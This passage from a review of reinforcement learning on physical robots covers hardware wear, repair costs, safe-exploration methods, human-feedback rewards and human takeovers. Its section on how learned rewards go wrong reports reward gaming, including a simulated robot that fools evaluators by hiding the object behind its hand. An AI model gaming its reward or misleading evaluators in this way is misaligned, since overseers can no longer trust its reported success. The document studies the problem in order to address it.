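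Ibarz and colleagues left robots running unattended and found that the ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, so the robots collected very dark images. They recommend checking samples of the data and starting to train on it early.

These arrangements still needed human labour. Levine and colleagues write that people intervened in data collection only to replace objects and switch the system on, but in their acknowledgements they thank three people for helping to maintain the robots. *QT-Opt* thanks two people for overseeing robot operations. Neither acknowledgement gives hours, so it's hard to say what "minimal human intervention" cost in wages.

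Many tasks are harder to reset than dropping an object into a bin. A robot that has screwed a cap onto a bottle must unscrew it before it can practise again, and Ibarz and colleagues point out that resetting can be as hard as the task itself. Cutting food and welding metal can't be undone, so a person or another robot has to bring new material. Until someone automates the resets for such tasks, both sides of the comparison should include the wage of the person who does them.

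### Wear changes the robot during training

Ibarz and colleagues also kept running one of the best grasping policies from the arm experiments and measured its performance. Within 800 grasps on a single robot, wear on the fingers had reduced performance by a consistent 5 per cent, although nothing had broken and an observer might not have noticed a problem. At the average pace of *QT-Opt*, 800 grasps take a little over an hour.

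This kind of wear is awkward for reinforcement learning because data collected earlier no longer quite match the robot. Kober and colleagues note that learning on a real robot may never fully settle, since its behaviour keeps changing with temperature and wear. The effect can be much larger than 5 per cent. Ibarz and colleagues report that, in extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks because the robot had changed. Training is then partly a recurring cost, like maintenance.

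Wear can also spoil experiments. If a researcher tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second may do worse only because the fingers are more worn. Researchers can address this by alternating between policies, as OpenAI did in one of its comparisons on the Shadow Hand, but all the policies must then be ready at the start and the robot must keep working throughout.

Some policies tolerate wear well. The grippers in Levine and colleagues' experiment wore down at different rates and ended up with visibly different shapes, and the team argues that training across so many slightly different arms made the policy less sensitive to small variations in hardware. *DeXtreme* (2022) trained a policy in simulation to turn a cube with the Allegro Hand, a motor-driven robot hand, and ran most of its physical trials with a worn-out thumb that had a loose wire. The policy still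 turned the cube many times in a row, which surprised the team, and they took this as a sign that learned policies are robust. However, the fault was accidental and the team had no matching trials with an undamaged thumb, so the result doesn't show how much the fault reduced performance.

*Physical AI*, a 2026 monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a section on hardware drift that covers how robots can learn during operation without the learning hiding changes in their hardware.

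### Breakages, repairs and missing prices

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* calls hardware failures one of the key challenges of the project, even though OpenAI trained its block-turning policies entirely in simulation. The team ran only ten physical trials for each policy. Repairs took time and often changed something about the hand, so the team had to collect the results at different times. The best policy for turning the block with an unlocked wrist made from 1 to 50 turns in a row, and ten trials is a small sample for a result that varies so much.

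The joint that tilts the wrist up and down broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load. It was also involved in the most common way of dropping the block. When the team locked this joint and trained a new policy, the median number of turns rose from 13 to 28.5. Losing that movement seems to have helped with both the task and a source of breakages, although the team ran these trials at a different time from the others.

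The experience suggests that hardware failures still matter when a policy is trained in simulation, which weakens one objection to step 3. Simulation replaced 100 years of practice on the physical hand, but the team still had to test the policy on that hand, and a few dozen tests caused serious trouble.

OpenAI then improved the hardware for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). A wider wrist pulley reduced stress on the wrist tendon and more than tripled its usual life. Better tensioners made the finger tendons last about five to ten times as long. The team also built a monitoring system to find faults sooner. OpenAI gives the gains in tendon life as multiples of the earlier lifetimes but doesn't give those lifetimes in hours, so readers can't estimate how many tendons an experiment would use up.

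Waiting for a repair can be a bigger problem than the price of the part. Because repair turnaround was slow, the *DeXtreme* team regularly fixed its robot hand during the experiments, but the fixes never lasted. The team also says it lacked rigorous experiments for several of its observations because training was complex and results from real hardware came slowly.

Published repair prices are scarce. *LEAP Hand* (2023) puts the price of a tendon-driven hand such as the Shadow Hand above $100,000 and adds that these hands often need significant maintenance, but the purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of a new tendon. Ibarz and colleagues warn of "costly repairs", and Kober and colleagues write that repairs take money, physical labour and long waits, but neither group gives figures. OpenAI describes its broken Shadow Hand without reporting how many times it broke or what the repairs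 cost. For these robots, D in the break-even rule therefore remains a guess, and in the calculation above, guesses of $100 and $500 lead to opposite conclusions about hiring a guard.

The published records probably make hardware look more reliable than it is, because a team whose robot broke beyond repair halfway through training may have had nothing to publish. They may also be biased in the other direction, since researchers who propose a safer method have a reason to stress how dangerous the usual one is, but that affects their introductions more than their measurements.

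### Harm to surroundings and people

A robot in training can also damage whatever is near it. Ibarz and colleagues list falls, jerky movements and collisions among the dangers to the robot and its surroundings. There was little to damage in their own experiments, because the arms worked above bins of ordinary objects and Minitaur is small. The only harm to people they mention is the sore backs.

This good record can't be assumed to hold in a kitchen, where D would have to include a broken stove or a scalded child. Nobody should weigh an injury against wages as if it were a repair cost. The break-even rule is suitable only for deciding how to spend money on a robot that people have already separated from anything it could seriously hurt. Human intervention is one of several ways to provide that protection.

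### Restricting movement and force

The simplest protection is to make dangerous actions unavailable. In the grasping experiments, the software generated candidate movements and rejected unsafe ones. It used a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings to keep the gripper within the space above the bin, and it could also limit the arm's speed. Because the model didn't include the loose objects in the bin, Ibarz and colleagues recommend a force sensor at the end of the arm to stop it on impact. The learning algorithm treats a stopped movement as an action that had less effect than usual.

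A robot confined to the permitted space can't learn anything outside it. Levine and colleagues doubted that their policy would work on shelves or in narrow compartments, because it had practiced only over flat surfaces. Ibarz and colleagues also limit the recommendation to tasks in which little happens if the robot stops moving. An arm above a bin can stop safely, but a walking robot that stops in mid-step may fall over.

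To prevent breakages in its Rubik's Cube project, OpenAI lowered each motor's maximum torque to about what the robot hand needed to reach its commanded positions reliably. Setting these limits manually worked better than the team's automatic methods, but it took engineering time. Limits this tight presumably also rule out tasks that need a stronger grip.

### Smoother exploration

Random exploration is hard on motors and gearboxes. If the computer draws fresh noise at every step, the motor may have to push forwards at one moment and backwards at the next. One common remedy makes each piece of noise resemble the previous one:

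nₜ = ρ·nₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·εₜ

Here nₜ is the noise that the computer adds to the action at step t, εₜ is a fresh random number, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous noise carries over. With ρ = 0.9, the noise covers the same range as before, but the typical change from one step to the next is only about a third as large, so the robot moves more smoothly.

Ibarz and colleagues report that smoothed noise, penalties for jerky movement, and filters that remove rapid changes from the commands all work well. Each may need extra tuning or data from the user. Smoothing also makes sudden movements rare, which could be a disadvantage in tasks that need them, such as catching a falling object.

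### Recovery policies

Another approach is to train two policies, one for the task and one for recovery. In a walking experiment that Ibarz and colleagues describe, the software learned to predict when the robot was about to fall. The walking policy ran until a fall seemed likely, and then a policy for standing up took over. Both policies improved with practice, and training them together greatly reduced the number of falls.

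A program needs examples of trouble to recognize it. Some systems learn the probability of an accident directly from experience, as in the drone study *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, which Ibarz and colleagues cite. Others train several predictors and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the situation is unfamiliar. This requires fewer accidents, but a cautious system may keep avoiding unfamiliar situations, which are where the robot has most to learn.

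Hand-written rules can serve as a last defence, for instance by shutting the robot down if power or acceleration exceeds a limit. These rules need careful tuning and good sensors, but they have proved useful when policies that passed every safety check in simulation misbehaved on the real robot.

### Constraints in place of penalties

A designer could also subtract points for dangerous behaviour, but the right size of such a penalty is hard to know. A *constrained Markov decision process* avoids the choice. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, with its states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a separate safety cost k and a budget d for it:

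maximize E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗkₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over many episodes, and r and γ are the reward and the discount factor, as before. The designer might set k to 1 whenever the robot tilts beyond a certain angle and to 0 otherwise. The policy should then maximize reward while keeping the expected discounted amount of tilting beyond that angle within the budget.

One way to solve the problem is to train on the combined score rₜ − λkₜ and let the software adjust λ. λ rises when the robot exceeds its budget, so that tilting lowers the score more, and falls towards zero when the robot stays well below the budget. The designer then only has to decide how much tilting is acceptable, not how many metres of progress one dangerous tilt is worth.

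Ibarz and colleagues set limits on the sideways and forward tilt of their walking robots and found that constraints usually performed better than penalties. They explain that a constraint has no effect on learning while the robot satisfies it, whereas a penalty keeps competing with the main reward. Their robot would certainly stay upright if it remained within the limits throughout training. But limits that are too strict restrict exploration and slow learning.

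The formula limits an average, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. It also describes the policy that training should eventually produce, and the robot may violate the constraint many times before then. Even a small budget per episode can add up over a long training run. If k counts breakages and d is 1/1,000 with no discounting, a robot that meets the constraint can still break about ten times in 10,000 episodes, as in the calculation at the start. To choose d sensibly, the designer needs to know how many episodes training will take and what a repair costs.

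### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a different kind of safety requirement in 2012, one that Kober and colleagues list among the main approaches to safe exploration. The robot may explore as long as it can always get back to where it came from. Since outcomes are uncertain, the requirement takes the form of a probability:

P(the robot can return to its starting state) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small risk that the designer accepts. This covers accidents that a force limit would miss. An arm that gently pushes its only object out of reach has damaged nothing, but it can't continue practising until someone fetches the object. A wheeled robot that rolls down a slope too steep to climb is in a similar position.

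To meet the requirement, the robot needs a reasonably good model of its surroundings so that it can predict whether it could return, but it explores partly to build that model. A robot that knows little will have to stay close to its starting point and extend its range slowly. Taken strictly, the requirement also forbids cutting, welding and every other irreversible task, and even grasping, because each grasp wears the fingers slightly. In practice, the designer has to decide which changes count, for example by ignoring wear and requiring only that the arm and the object can return to their places.

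In 2002, Perkins and Barto proposed restricting the robot to switching between controllers that engineers have already designed to be safe. According to Kober and colleagues, the switching is then always safe and the robot is guaranteed a basic level of performance, even before it has learned anything. The guarantee depends on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that every controller must decrease. The system must then end up near the function's lowest point, much as a marble in a bowl ends up near the bottom. The engineers have to find such a function and build the controllers first, so they must already understand the task well.

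### Hardware that survives mistakes

All of these methods lower q, the chance of damage. Cheaper or tougher hardware can also lower D, without restricting what the robot may learn. The $2,500 hand that Zhu and colleagues built is an early example. *LEAP Hand* describes another low-cost design, made from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts, and says in its introduction that few laboratories can study difficult hand movements because the hardware is expensive.

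Published reliability records for such hands are encouraging but short. *All the Feels* (2022) presents D'Manus, a 3D-printed hand with touch sensors, and reports that one copy ran for more than 400 hours over eight months without breaking. *ORCA* (2025) describes a tendon-driven hand that repeatedly performed and reset a task for over seven hours before the team ended the run.

If a hand fails at random at a constant rate and has a 5 per cent chance of surviving T hours without a failure, its average time between failures is about T/3. The D'Manus hand's 400 hours without a breakage therefore make it unlikely that it fails more often than about once every 133 hours. By the same reasoning, the ORCA hand's seven hours make it unlikely only that it fails more often than about once every two and a half hours. It may be far more reliable than that, but seven hours are too few to tell. ORCA was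 also running a policy that imitated human demonstrations, which is probably gentler on the fingers than random exploration.

*RBO Hand 3* (2022) describes a soft hand that moves by inflating its fingers. The paper reports too few failures to calculate an average time between them. The developers still expected parts to fail eventually, and made the hand very easy to repair, so that a damaged finger or air-filled actuator can be removed and replaced. For a laboratory, easy repair may be as good as durability, because it cuts the waiting time that troubled the *DeXtreme* team.

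Tougher hardware may do some things less well. The slightly flexible gripper in Levine and colleagues' experiment adapted to oddly shaped objects, but it held them loosely and often let them slip. Sometimes the expected disadvantage doesn't appear. The *DeXtreme* team was pleasantly surprised by the agility of the Allegro Hand, which they had expected to be too large and clumsy for fast movements because it uses motors in place of tendons.

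Two-legged robots need a different solution, because a soft or cheap body doesn't stop them from falling. Researchers at Disney have therefore trained such robots to fall with less damage. In simulation, the policy earns reward for softening the impact, protecting fragile parts and ending up in a pose the user has chosen. The team then tested it on a real robot. Falling this way reduces the damage from each fall but not the number of falls, so its value during training depends on how often the robot falls and how quickly it can get up again without help.

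## Experiments in which people supply the reward

When no instrument can measure the result of a task, such as tidying a table, a person can look at what the robot did and judge it. Scoring every moment of a robot's practice would take far too long, so researchers have looked for methods that need only a few judgements. These methods differ mainly in how they interpret a judgement.

### Ratings

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in 2009. A trainer watches the robot and signals approval or disapproval. The software learns a function H(s, a), which predicts the rating the trainer would give to action a in state s, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, because it assumes that the trainer has already thought ahead. For example, a trainer approves of a hand moving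 towards a door handle because the door will open later.

This makes learning quick, but the trainer has to supply all the foresight. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call such learners myopic and say they tend to overfit, though these learners have worked in several applications. TAMER spreads each rating over the recent past to allow for the trainer's reaction time. Even then, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, it can be unclear whether the trainer was rating one moment or a whole sequence.

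COACH, a later method, starts from an observation about trainers. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presents experiments in which people's ratings depended on how well the learner was already doing. A trainer may praise a clumsy reach at first and criticize the same reach an hour later. A program that predicts ratings would have to conclude that reaching had become a worse idea. COACH instead treats the rating as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

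A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after action a if the robot then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total to expect if the policy chooses as it usually does. Suppose that moving left is worth 4, moving right is worth 6, and the policy picks each half the time. The usual result is 5, so moving right has an advantage of +1. Once the policy moves right nine times out of ten, the usual result is 5.8 and the advantage of moving right is only +0.2. A trainer whose praise fades as the robot improves is therefore giving roughly the right numbers. The software uses each rating f to adjust the policy's parameters θ:

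Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action and α sets the size of the adjustment. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing.

The COACH team taught several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to learning from raw images, but tested it in the video game Minecraft. Both methods are now rarely used on robot arms. In recent systems, people more often label whether an episode succeeded after it ends, and *EvoHIL* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a success classifier before the robot starts to learn. One reason for the change is that a COACH robot learns only while the trainer is giving feedback, so an extra hour of practice takes an extra hour of the trainer's time.

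### Comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, separated the robot's practice time from the time people spent giving feedback. For each comparison, a person watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. A reward model trained on these answers then scored the rest of the robot's behaviour.

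To learn from a comparison, the software needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, gives the chance that the person prefers the first clip:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted probability that the person picks the first is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 88 per cent. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the person's answers more probable, with a penalty of −log P for each answer, where P is its predicted probability. The penalty is 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the model much more. The team also assumed that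 people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 88 per cent to 84 and limits the effect of a careless click.

In a continuous cycle, the software trained the policy with the current reward model, picked new pairs of clips for people to compare, and updated the reward model with their answers. The team trained three copies of the reward model and chose the pairs on which the copies' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

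The main robotics test used eight simulated tasks with existing reward formulas, which the team hid from the learner. Policies trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Each comparison takes a person three to five seconds, so 700 take 35 to 60 minutes. A human answer was 50% to 100% as useful as one that a program computed from the true reward, except in a task with a four-legged robot. There the human answers were better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. But each human result comes from a single training run, and in two of the tasks an author gave the answers.

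Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large torques from the tasks' standard reward formulas, because nobody can see a torque in a video. Gu and colleagues' reward formula for the door task has a similar penalty. A person judging video clips can't replace it, so on a physical arm somebody would still have to write that part of the reward.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) is a rare report of how long people spent on both giving feedback and writing a reward by hand. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The team then spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick. The formula worked, but the team judged the resulting backflip much less elegant.

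The method didn't save the robot's time, because the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice. A physical robot would have to jump continuously for almost three days to get that much practice, and falls would probably end the experiment before then.

### Pictures of success

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues in Berkeley (2019) reduced the practice time on a real arm to a few hours. They asked the user for photographs of the finished task and used them to train a classifier to recognize success. The robot's reward was the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the current camera image showed a success.

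If the classifier stops learning before the robot starts, the robot can find images that are unlike anything in the training data and that the classifier wrongly accepts. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, had proposed a remedy called VICE:

1. The user supplies examples of the goal.
2. The robot practises, and the software stores what it sees.
3. The classifier learns to tell the user's examples from the robot's own recent images.
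4. The policy trains on the new scores, and the cycle repeats from the second step.

An image that the classifier mistakes for a success soon joins the negative examples and stops earning reward. Images of real successes join the negatives too, but they still score well because they resemble the user's goal examples. Maintaining this balance takes many goal examples. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE usually needed around 50,000 of them for tasks with images, as well as millions of steps of practice.

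Their version, VICE-RAQ, reuses old practice data and adds questions to the user ("RAQ" stands for reinforcement learning with active queries). At fixed intervals, the software picks the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success and asks the user whether it is one. This worked better than the more common strategy of asking about the most doubtful image. The policy is trained to reach high-scoring images, so a false success does harm when it is among them. The image is added to the goal examples if the user says yes and otherwise stays among the negatives.

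The team also trained the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. This made its scores change gradually, so the robot received partial reward for getting close to the goal, much as it would with a shaped reward.

The tests used a seven-jointed Sawyer arm whose only input was a small colour image. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, or slide a book into a free slot on a shelf. The user provided 80 pictures of successful outcomes for each task. The last four columns show how many of ten trials succeeded after training.

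| Task | Questions | Practice | VICE-RAQ | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 1.5 hours | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloth | 50 | 4 hours | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Book | 75 | 3 hours | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Ten successes in ten trials could come from an imperfect policy, since one that succeeds only 74 per cent of the time would get that score about once in every twenty sets of ten trials. Luck may also have affected the figures for the weaker methods. In simulation, where the team trained every method five times, both of the partial versions varied a great deal between runs. The zeros in the last column are more convincing because they occur in all three tasks.

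Labelling took little effort. For the mug task, the user answered 25 questions over 6,200 steps, or one every three and a half minutes. Someone still had to stay within reach for the whole session.

### Answers from strangers on the web

*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes GEAR, a system that lets people give feedback from outside the laboratory. Paid workers view pairs of robot states on a website and choose the state in each pair that is closer to the goal. GEAR estimates a state's distance from the goal, d, from their answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula with −d in place of R.

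GEAR uses this distance to choose where the robot should explore next, not as a reward. The software discards places that the robot probably can't reach from its current position, then favours those with a small estimated distance. The robot goes to the chosen place and moves at random for a while. Its policy learns to reach places by treating wherever the robot ended up as if that had been the goal. A wrong answer from a worker can therefore send the robot on a useless detour, but it doesn't directly teach a wrong movement. Once the robot reaches the goal, the software makes the starting position the new goal, so practice continues without a reset.

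Balsells and colleagues tested their method on two physical robots. A TurtleBot learned to cross a furnished room between opposite corners over eight hours of practice, with 453 answers from 40 workers. A Franka arm learned to push a bowl across a small arena in one hour, with 200 answers from 22 workers. Both robots began with about ten demonstrations, and someone had to nudge the bowl out of a corner roughly every half hour. The researchers report that both policies improved continuously, but they compared their method with others only in simulation.

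Workers earned $0.50 for each set of 12 questions, which took about two minutes. In a related experiment in a simulated maze, four questions in each set were checks with known answers. If the physical tests used the same split, the TurtleBot's 453 answers cost less than $30 and took under two hours of work. The maze results suggest that expertise matters little for such simple questions, because the robot learned about as well from 66 screened crowd workers as from people who mostly had a background in computer science or robotics.

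However, a programmer could have written a reward for these robots in one line, so they didn't lack one in the way that step 2 describes. An overhead camera tracked coloured markers on the TurtleBot, and another camera located the bowl with a colour filter. From these, the software could calculate how far each was from its goal, and that distance could have been the reward. Straight-line distance is misleading when a sofa is in the TurtleBot's way, and the workers could correct for that. It is harder to see what they added for a bowl in an open arena.

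GEAR outperformed a method with a hand-written shaped reward in simulation, but the team partly attributes this to the other method's less data-efficient learning algorithm. A program answered the questions in those comparisons, so the result provides little evidence about the value of human answers.

### Correcting a pretrained reward model

Newer systems rarely train a reward model from scratch. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate images to text. Its scores roughly track progress on a task, but they often don't fit a particular arm or the situations that come up during practice. The paper's method, ARHI, leaves the network unchanged and makes small corrections to its scores while the robot learns. The corrections come from occasional human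 interventions, which the software converts into frequent training signals for both the reward model and the policy.

Across six tasks on a real arm, ARHI needed 28.0 per cent less human effort than other methods, and its performance fell 47.6 per cent less when conditions changed. For example, if another method's success rate fell by 20 points, ARHI's would fall by about 10.5. Because the human interventions train the policy as well as the reward, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the better reward.

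*EvoHIL* applies a similar idea to success classifiers. During training, a person's confirmations reveal some of the classifier's mistakes. Unlike most systems, EvoHIL uses these confirmations to correct the classifier.

### CyberSteer: a learned reward against a simple formula

In his dissertation, Goecks compared a learned reward with a hand-written one. The experiment, CyberSteer, ran entirely in the drone simulator AirSim. The drone flew forward at constant speed and height and had to steer around obstacles. A non-expert pilot first flew it for 12,000 steps.

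Goecks turned the pilot's flying into a reward in two ways. In one version, a network learned to tell the pilot's actions from random ones, and the reward was

r = r_max · (2p − 1)

where p is the estimated probability that an action came from the pilot. The other version trained a network to copy the pilot and compared the drone's action with the copy's. With e as the squared difference between the two, the reward was

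r = r_max · (1 − √e)

(The formula has a minus sign in front of it in the dissertation, which contradicts the stated range of the reward.) The comparison policy used the same learning algorithm, but its reward was the fraction of the course that the drone had covered.

Goecks reports that after 500 episodes of about 30 seconds each, the copying version of CyberSteer did "seven orders of magnitude" better than both the other version and the rival method, but his summary of the same experiment calls the improvement "seven-fold". The comparison measured how closely the drone matched human behaviour, as scored by the learned rewards themselves, and the rival method had never been trained for that. All three completed about the same amount of the task. Both CyberSteer versions also got worse after the first 100 episodes.

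In this experiment, several minutes of piloting produced a reward about as good for task completion as a formula that takes one line to write. That result doesn't support the claim in the dissertation's abstract that rewards learned from people speed up learning compared with handcrafted ones. A learned reward could still be useful for a drone that can't measure its progress, but because it rewards flying like the pilot, a drone would lose points for taking a better route than the pilot's.

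### How learned rewards go wrong

The fixed classifier in the Sawyer experiment is the clearest physical example of reward gaming with a human-trained reward. It was trained on the user's pictures and scored the robot, yet the robot never completed a task. As the table above shows, continually adding negative examples raised successes on the book task from zero to six but did not help with the mug. Asking the user questions, without adding negatives, led to six successes with the mug and none with the book. Only the combination worked in all three tasks.

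A reward model can also go out of date. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with a pretrained model, which had trouble telling near-successes from successes on a real arm, so people had to keep intervening.

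More feedback doesn't help if the person's judgement is wrong. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so, by putting its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly learned what they approved of. More answers from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake. The reward model allows for random answers, but that doesn't help either, because the evaluators were all likely to make the same error.

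OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, and says this dealt with the problem. It gives no success rates from before and after the change. On a physical robot, the gripper's encoders could detect this trick without a human observer.

A similar trick could fool VICE-RAQ's users, since they also judge single camera images. This was unlikely in the method's three tasks, because a mug on a coaster or a book on a shelf stays in plain view.

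### Whether the robots needed a person

These experiments support part of step 4. People can supply a usable reward for a physical robot, and with the right algorithm they can do so by giving a few dozen to a few hundred simple answers. The cloth task is the best case for human judgement, because "smooth and without wrinkles" is easy to see and hard to express as a formula.

According to step 4, human input also makes learning safer, but the experiments above offer very little evidence for this. None of them compares breakages or collisions with and without a human reward. Balsells and colleagues list unsafe exploration among the limitations of GEAR, and a worker who answers questions on a website can't stop a robot that is about to fall down the stairs. An evaluator can mark dangerous behaviour as bad only after the robot has tried it.

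Whether human input was necessary depends on how well a good hand-written reward would have worked on the same robot. Singh and colleagues tested a hand-written reward on the real arm only for the task of draping a cloth over a box. The reward was based on the distance between the hand and a target position, and the policy trained with it received no camera images. The hand moved to the target in a straight line, but the cloth didn't end up over the box. Because this policy differed from the others in both its reward and its inputs, its failure can't be attributed to the reward alone.

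The mug task would have made a fairer test. An overhead camera could track the mug and the coaster, and the reward could be minus the distance between them. The arm, the policy's input images and the 6,200 steps would stay the same. If this formula also led to ten successes out of ten, the user's pictures and answers would have saved only the work of building a tracker, a real benefit but a much smaller one than that claimed in step 4. If the formula failed, the case for human judgement would be far stronger.

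In simulation, the team compared VICE-RAQ with an exact sparse reward on the task of opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees. VICE-RAQ succeeded almost every time, while the sparse reward failed in nearly every training run. But a sparse reward is a weak baseline. The simulator provided the exact angle of the door, so the team could also have tried a shaped reward like that of Gu and colleagues.

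## Experiments in which people demonstrate and take over

A person who steers a robot's arm can show it how to move a memory card into its slot, while someone who judges its attempts can only report that the card isn't in. Taking over in time may also keep the card from snapping. Researchers have used this steering in at least three ways. The robot can copy the person's actions, treat the takeover as a sign that it made a mistake, or keep its own actions close to the person's.

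### Why copying drifts

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. A network learns from demonstrations to predict the person's action from what the robot observes at each step. Training minimizes

Σₜ ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

where sₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the person's action and π(sₜ) is the policy's prediction. This needs no reward, and the robot makes no attempts of its own until training is over, so it seems to deal with steps 2 and 3 of the argument together.

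Goecks and colleagues explain that demonstrations typically follow stable paths, so the recordings contain little about how to return to one. Once the policy is in control, a small error takes the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse.

Suppose a cloned policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. It spends an average of about 11 steps off course in a 150-step episode and about 41 in a 300-step episode, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the time off course.

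DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects extra labels for the situations that a cloned policy gets itself into:

1. The policy learns from demonstrations.
2. It controls the robot, and the computer records what happens.
3. A person states what they would have done at each recorded moment.
4. The computer adds these answers to the training data, the policy learns from the larger set, and the cycle repeats from the second step.

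This deals with the drift but doesn't protect the hardware, because the policy controls the drone or arm while the person only supplies labels. In 2013, Ross and other colleagues used DAgger to teach a quadrotor to avoid collisions. According to Goecks and colleagues, the person labelled a slowed-down video after each run, when the drone had already missed the obstacle or hit it. It's also hard to express the difference between a slight correction and a sharp turn when the drone doesn't respond to the person's input.

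### Demonstrate first, then take over

A person who can take over during an episode can rescue the robot and teach it with the same action. In *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018) proposed an order for human input modelled on the way people teach each other. The person first demonstrates the task, then watches and takes over when necessary, then only evaluates the robot's behaviour. Finally, the robot practises by reinforcement learning, using a reward model learned from the person's earlier input. The system could move to the next stage when performance reaches a set level, when the person has no more data of one kind to give, or when the robot's actions start to look better than the person's.

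Goecks and colleagues tested the first two stages in a drone simulator. The task, which they call perching, was to land a quadrotor within half a metre of the centre of a small platform on top of a vehicle. Four participants each trained policies with 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes of human input. They did this with demonstrations only, with takeovers only, and with demonstrations in the first half and takeovers in the second. The team then ran each policy 100 times.

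After 20 episodes, the policy trained on both demonstrations and takeovers landed successfully 90 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for demonstrations alone. After eight episodes, the figures were 75 and 54 per cent. Takeovers alone did worst, because the policy began by acting randomly and there was little worth correcting. Across all four amounts of training, combining the two gave an average success rate about 13 percentage points higher than demonstrations alone and used 32 per cent less human data.

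The 32 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts recorded human actions. A takeover nearly always covers only part of an episode, so a method that replaces half of the demonstrations with takeovers will almost automatically record fewer actions. The figure also excludes the time people spent watching. The higher success rate is better evidence that corrections are especially informative, but with four participants, the 14-point difference after 20 episodes is only a little more than twice its standard error if the two conditions are treated as independent.

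The policy learned entirely by copying, so this experiment also didn't test reinforcement learning with human help. For comparison, the team ran a reinforcement learning program with a sparse reward for landing. It still couldn't land after 1,000 episodes when it had to operate all four controls. When the team fixed the rate of descent and the heading in advance, it landed every time after about 500 episodes. Fixing those two controls was another way for people to supply knowledge of the task, and it didn't require anyone to hold a joystick during training.

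### Takeovers as a brake

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues used takeovers mainly to prevent catastrophes. As Waytowich and colleagues describe the method, a person watches the learner, blocks any action that could lead to a catastrophe and substitutes another. The learner also receives a negative reward, so the takeover marks an error. Goecks and colleagues credit this approach with training programs "without a single catastrophe", but those programs played Atari video games, so no hardware was at risk.

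The drawback is how long a person has to watch. Waytowich and colleagues report that blocking alone does not scale to complex environments where learning takes millions of observations. Even at the pace of the door-opening arms, someone would have to watch around the clock for two weeks to cover the simulated humanoid's 25 million interactions.

One way to reduce this is to train software to do the blocking. Goecks and colleagues mention a proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier trained with human input recognizes unsafe states, and a policy learned from demonstrations then takes over. Another way is to make the robot learn from far less practice, so that a person can watch all of it.

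### HIL-SERL: a few hours of practice with a supervisor

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reduced training on physical arms to a few hours. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. The operator steers the arm to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A success classifier learns from them and provides a sparse reward.
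2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot practises. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls movement in three dimensions.
4. The computer puts the operator's actions into both the demonstration store and a separate practice store. The robot's own actions go only into the practice store.
5. The learning algorithm draws half of each batch of training data from each store and updates the policy while practice continues.
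6. The operator takes over less often as the robot improves.

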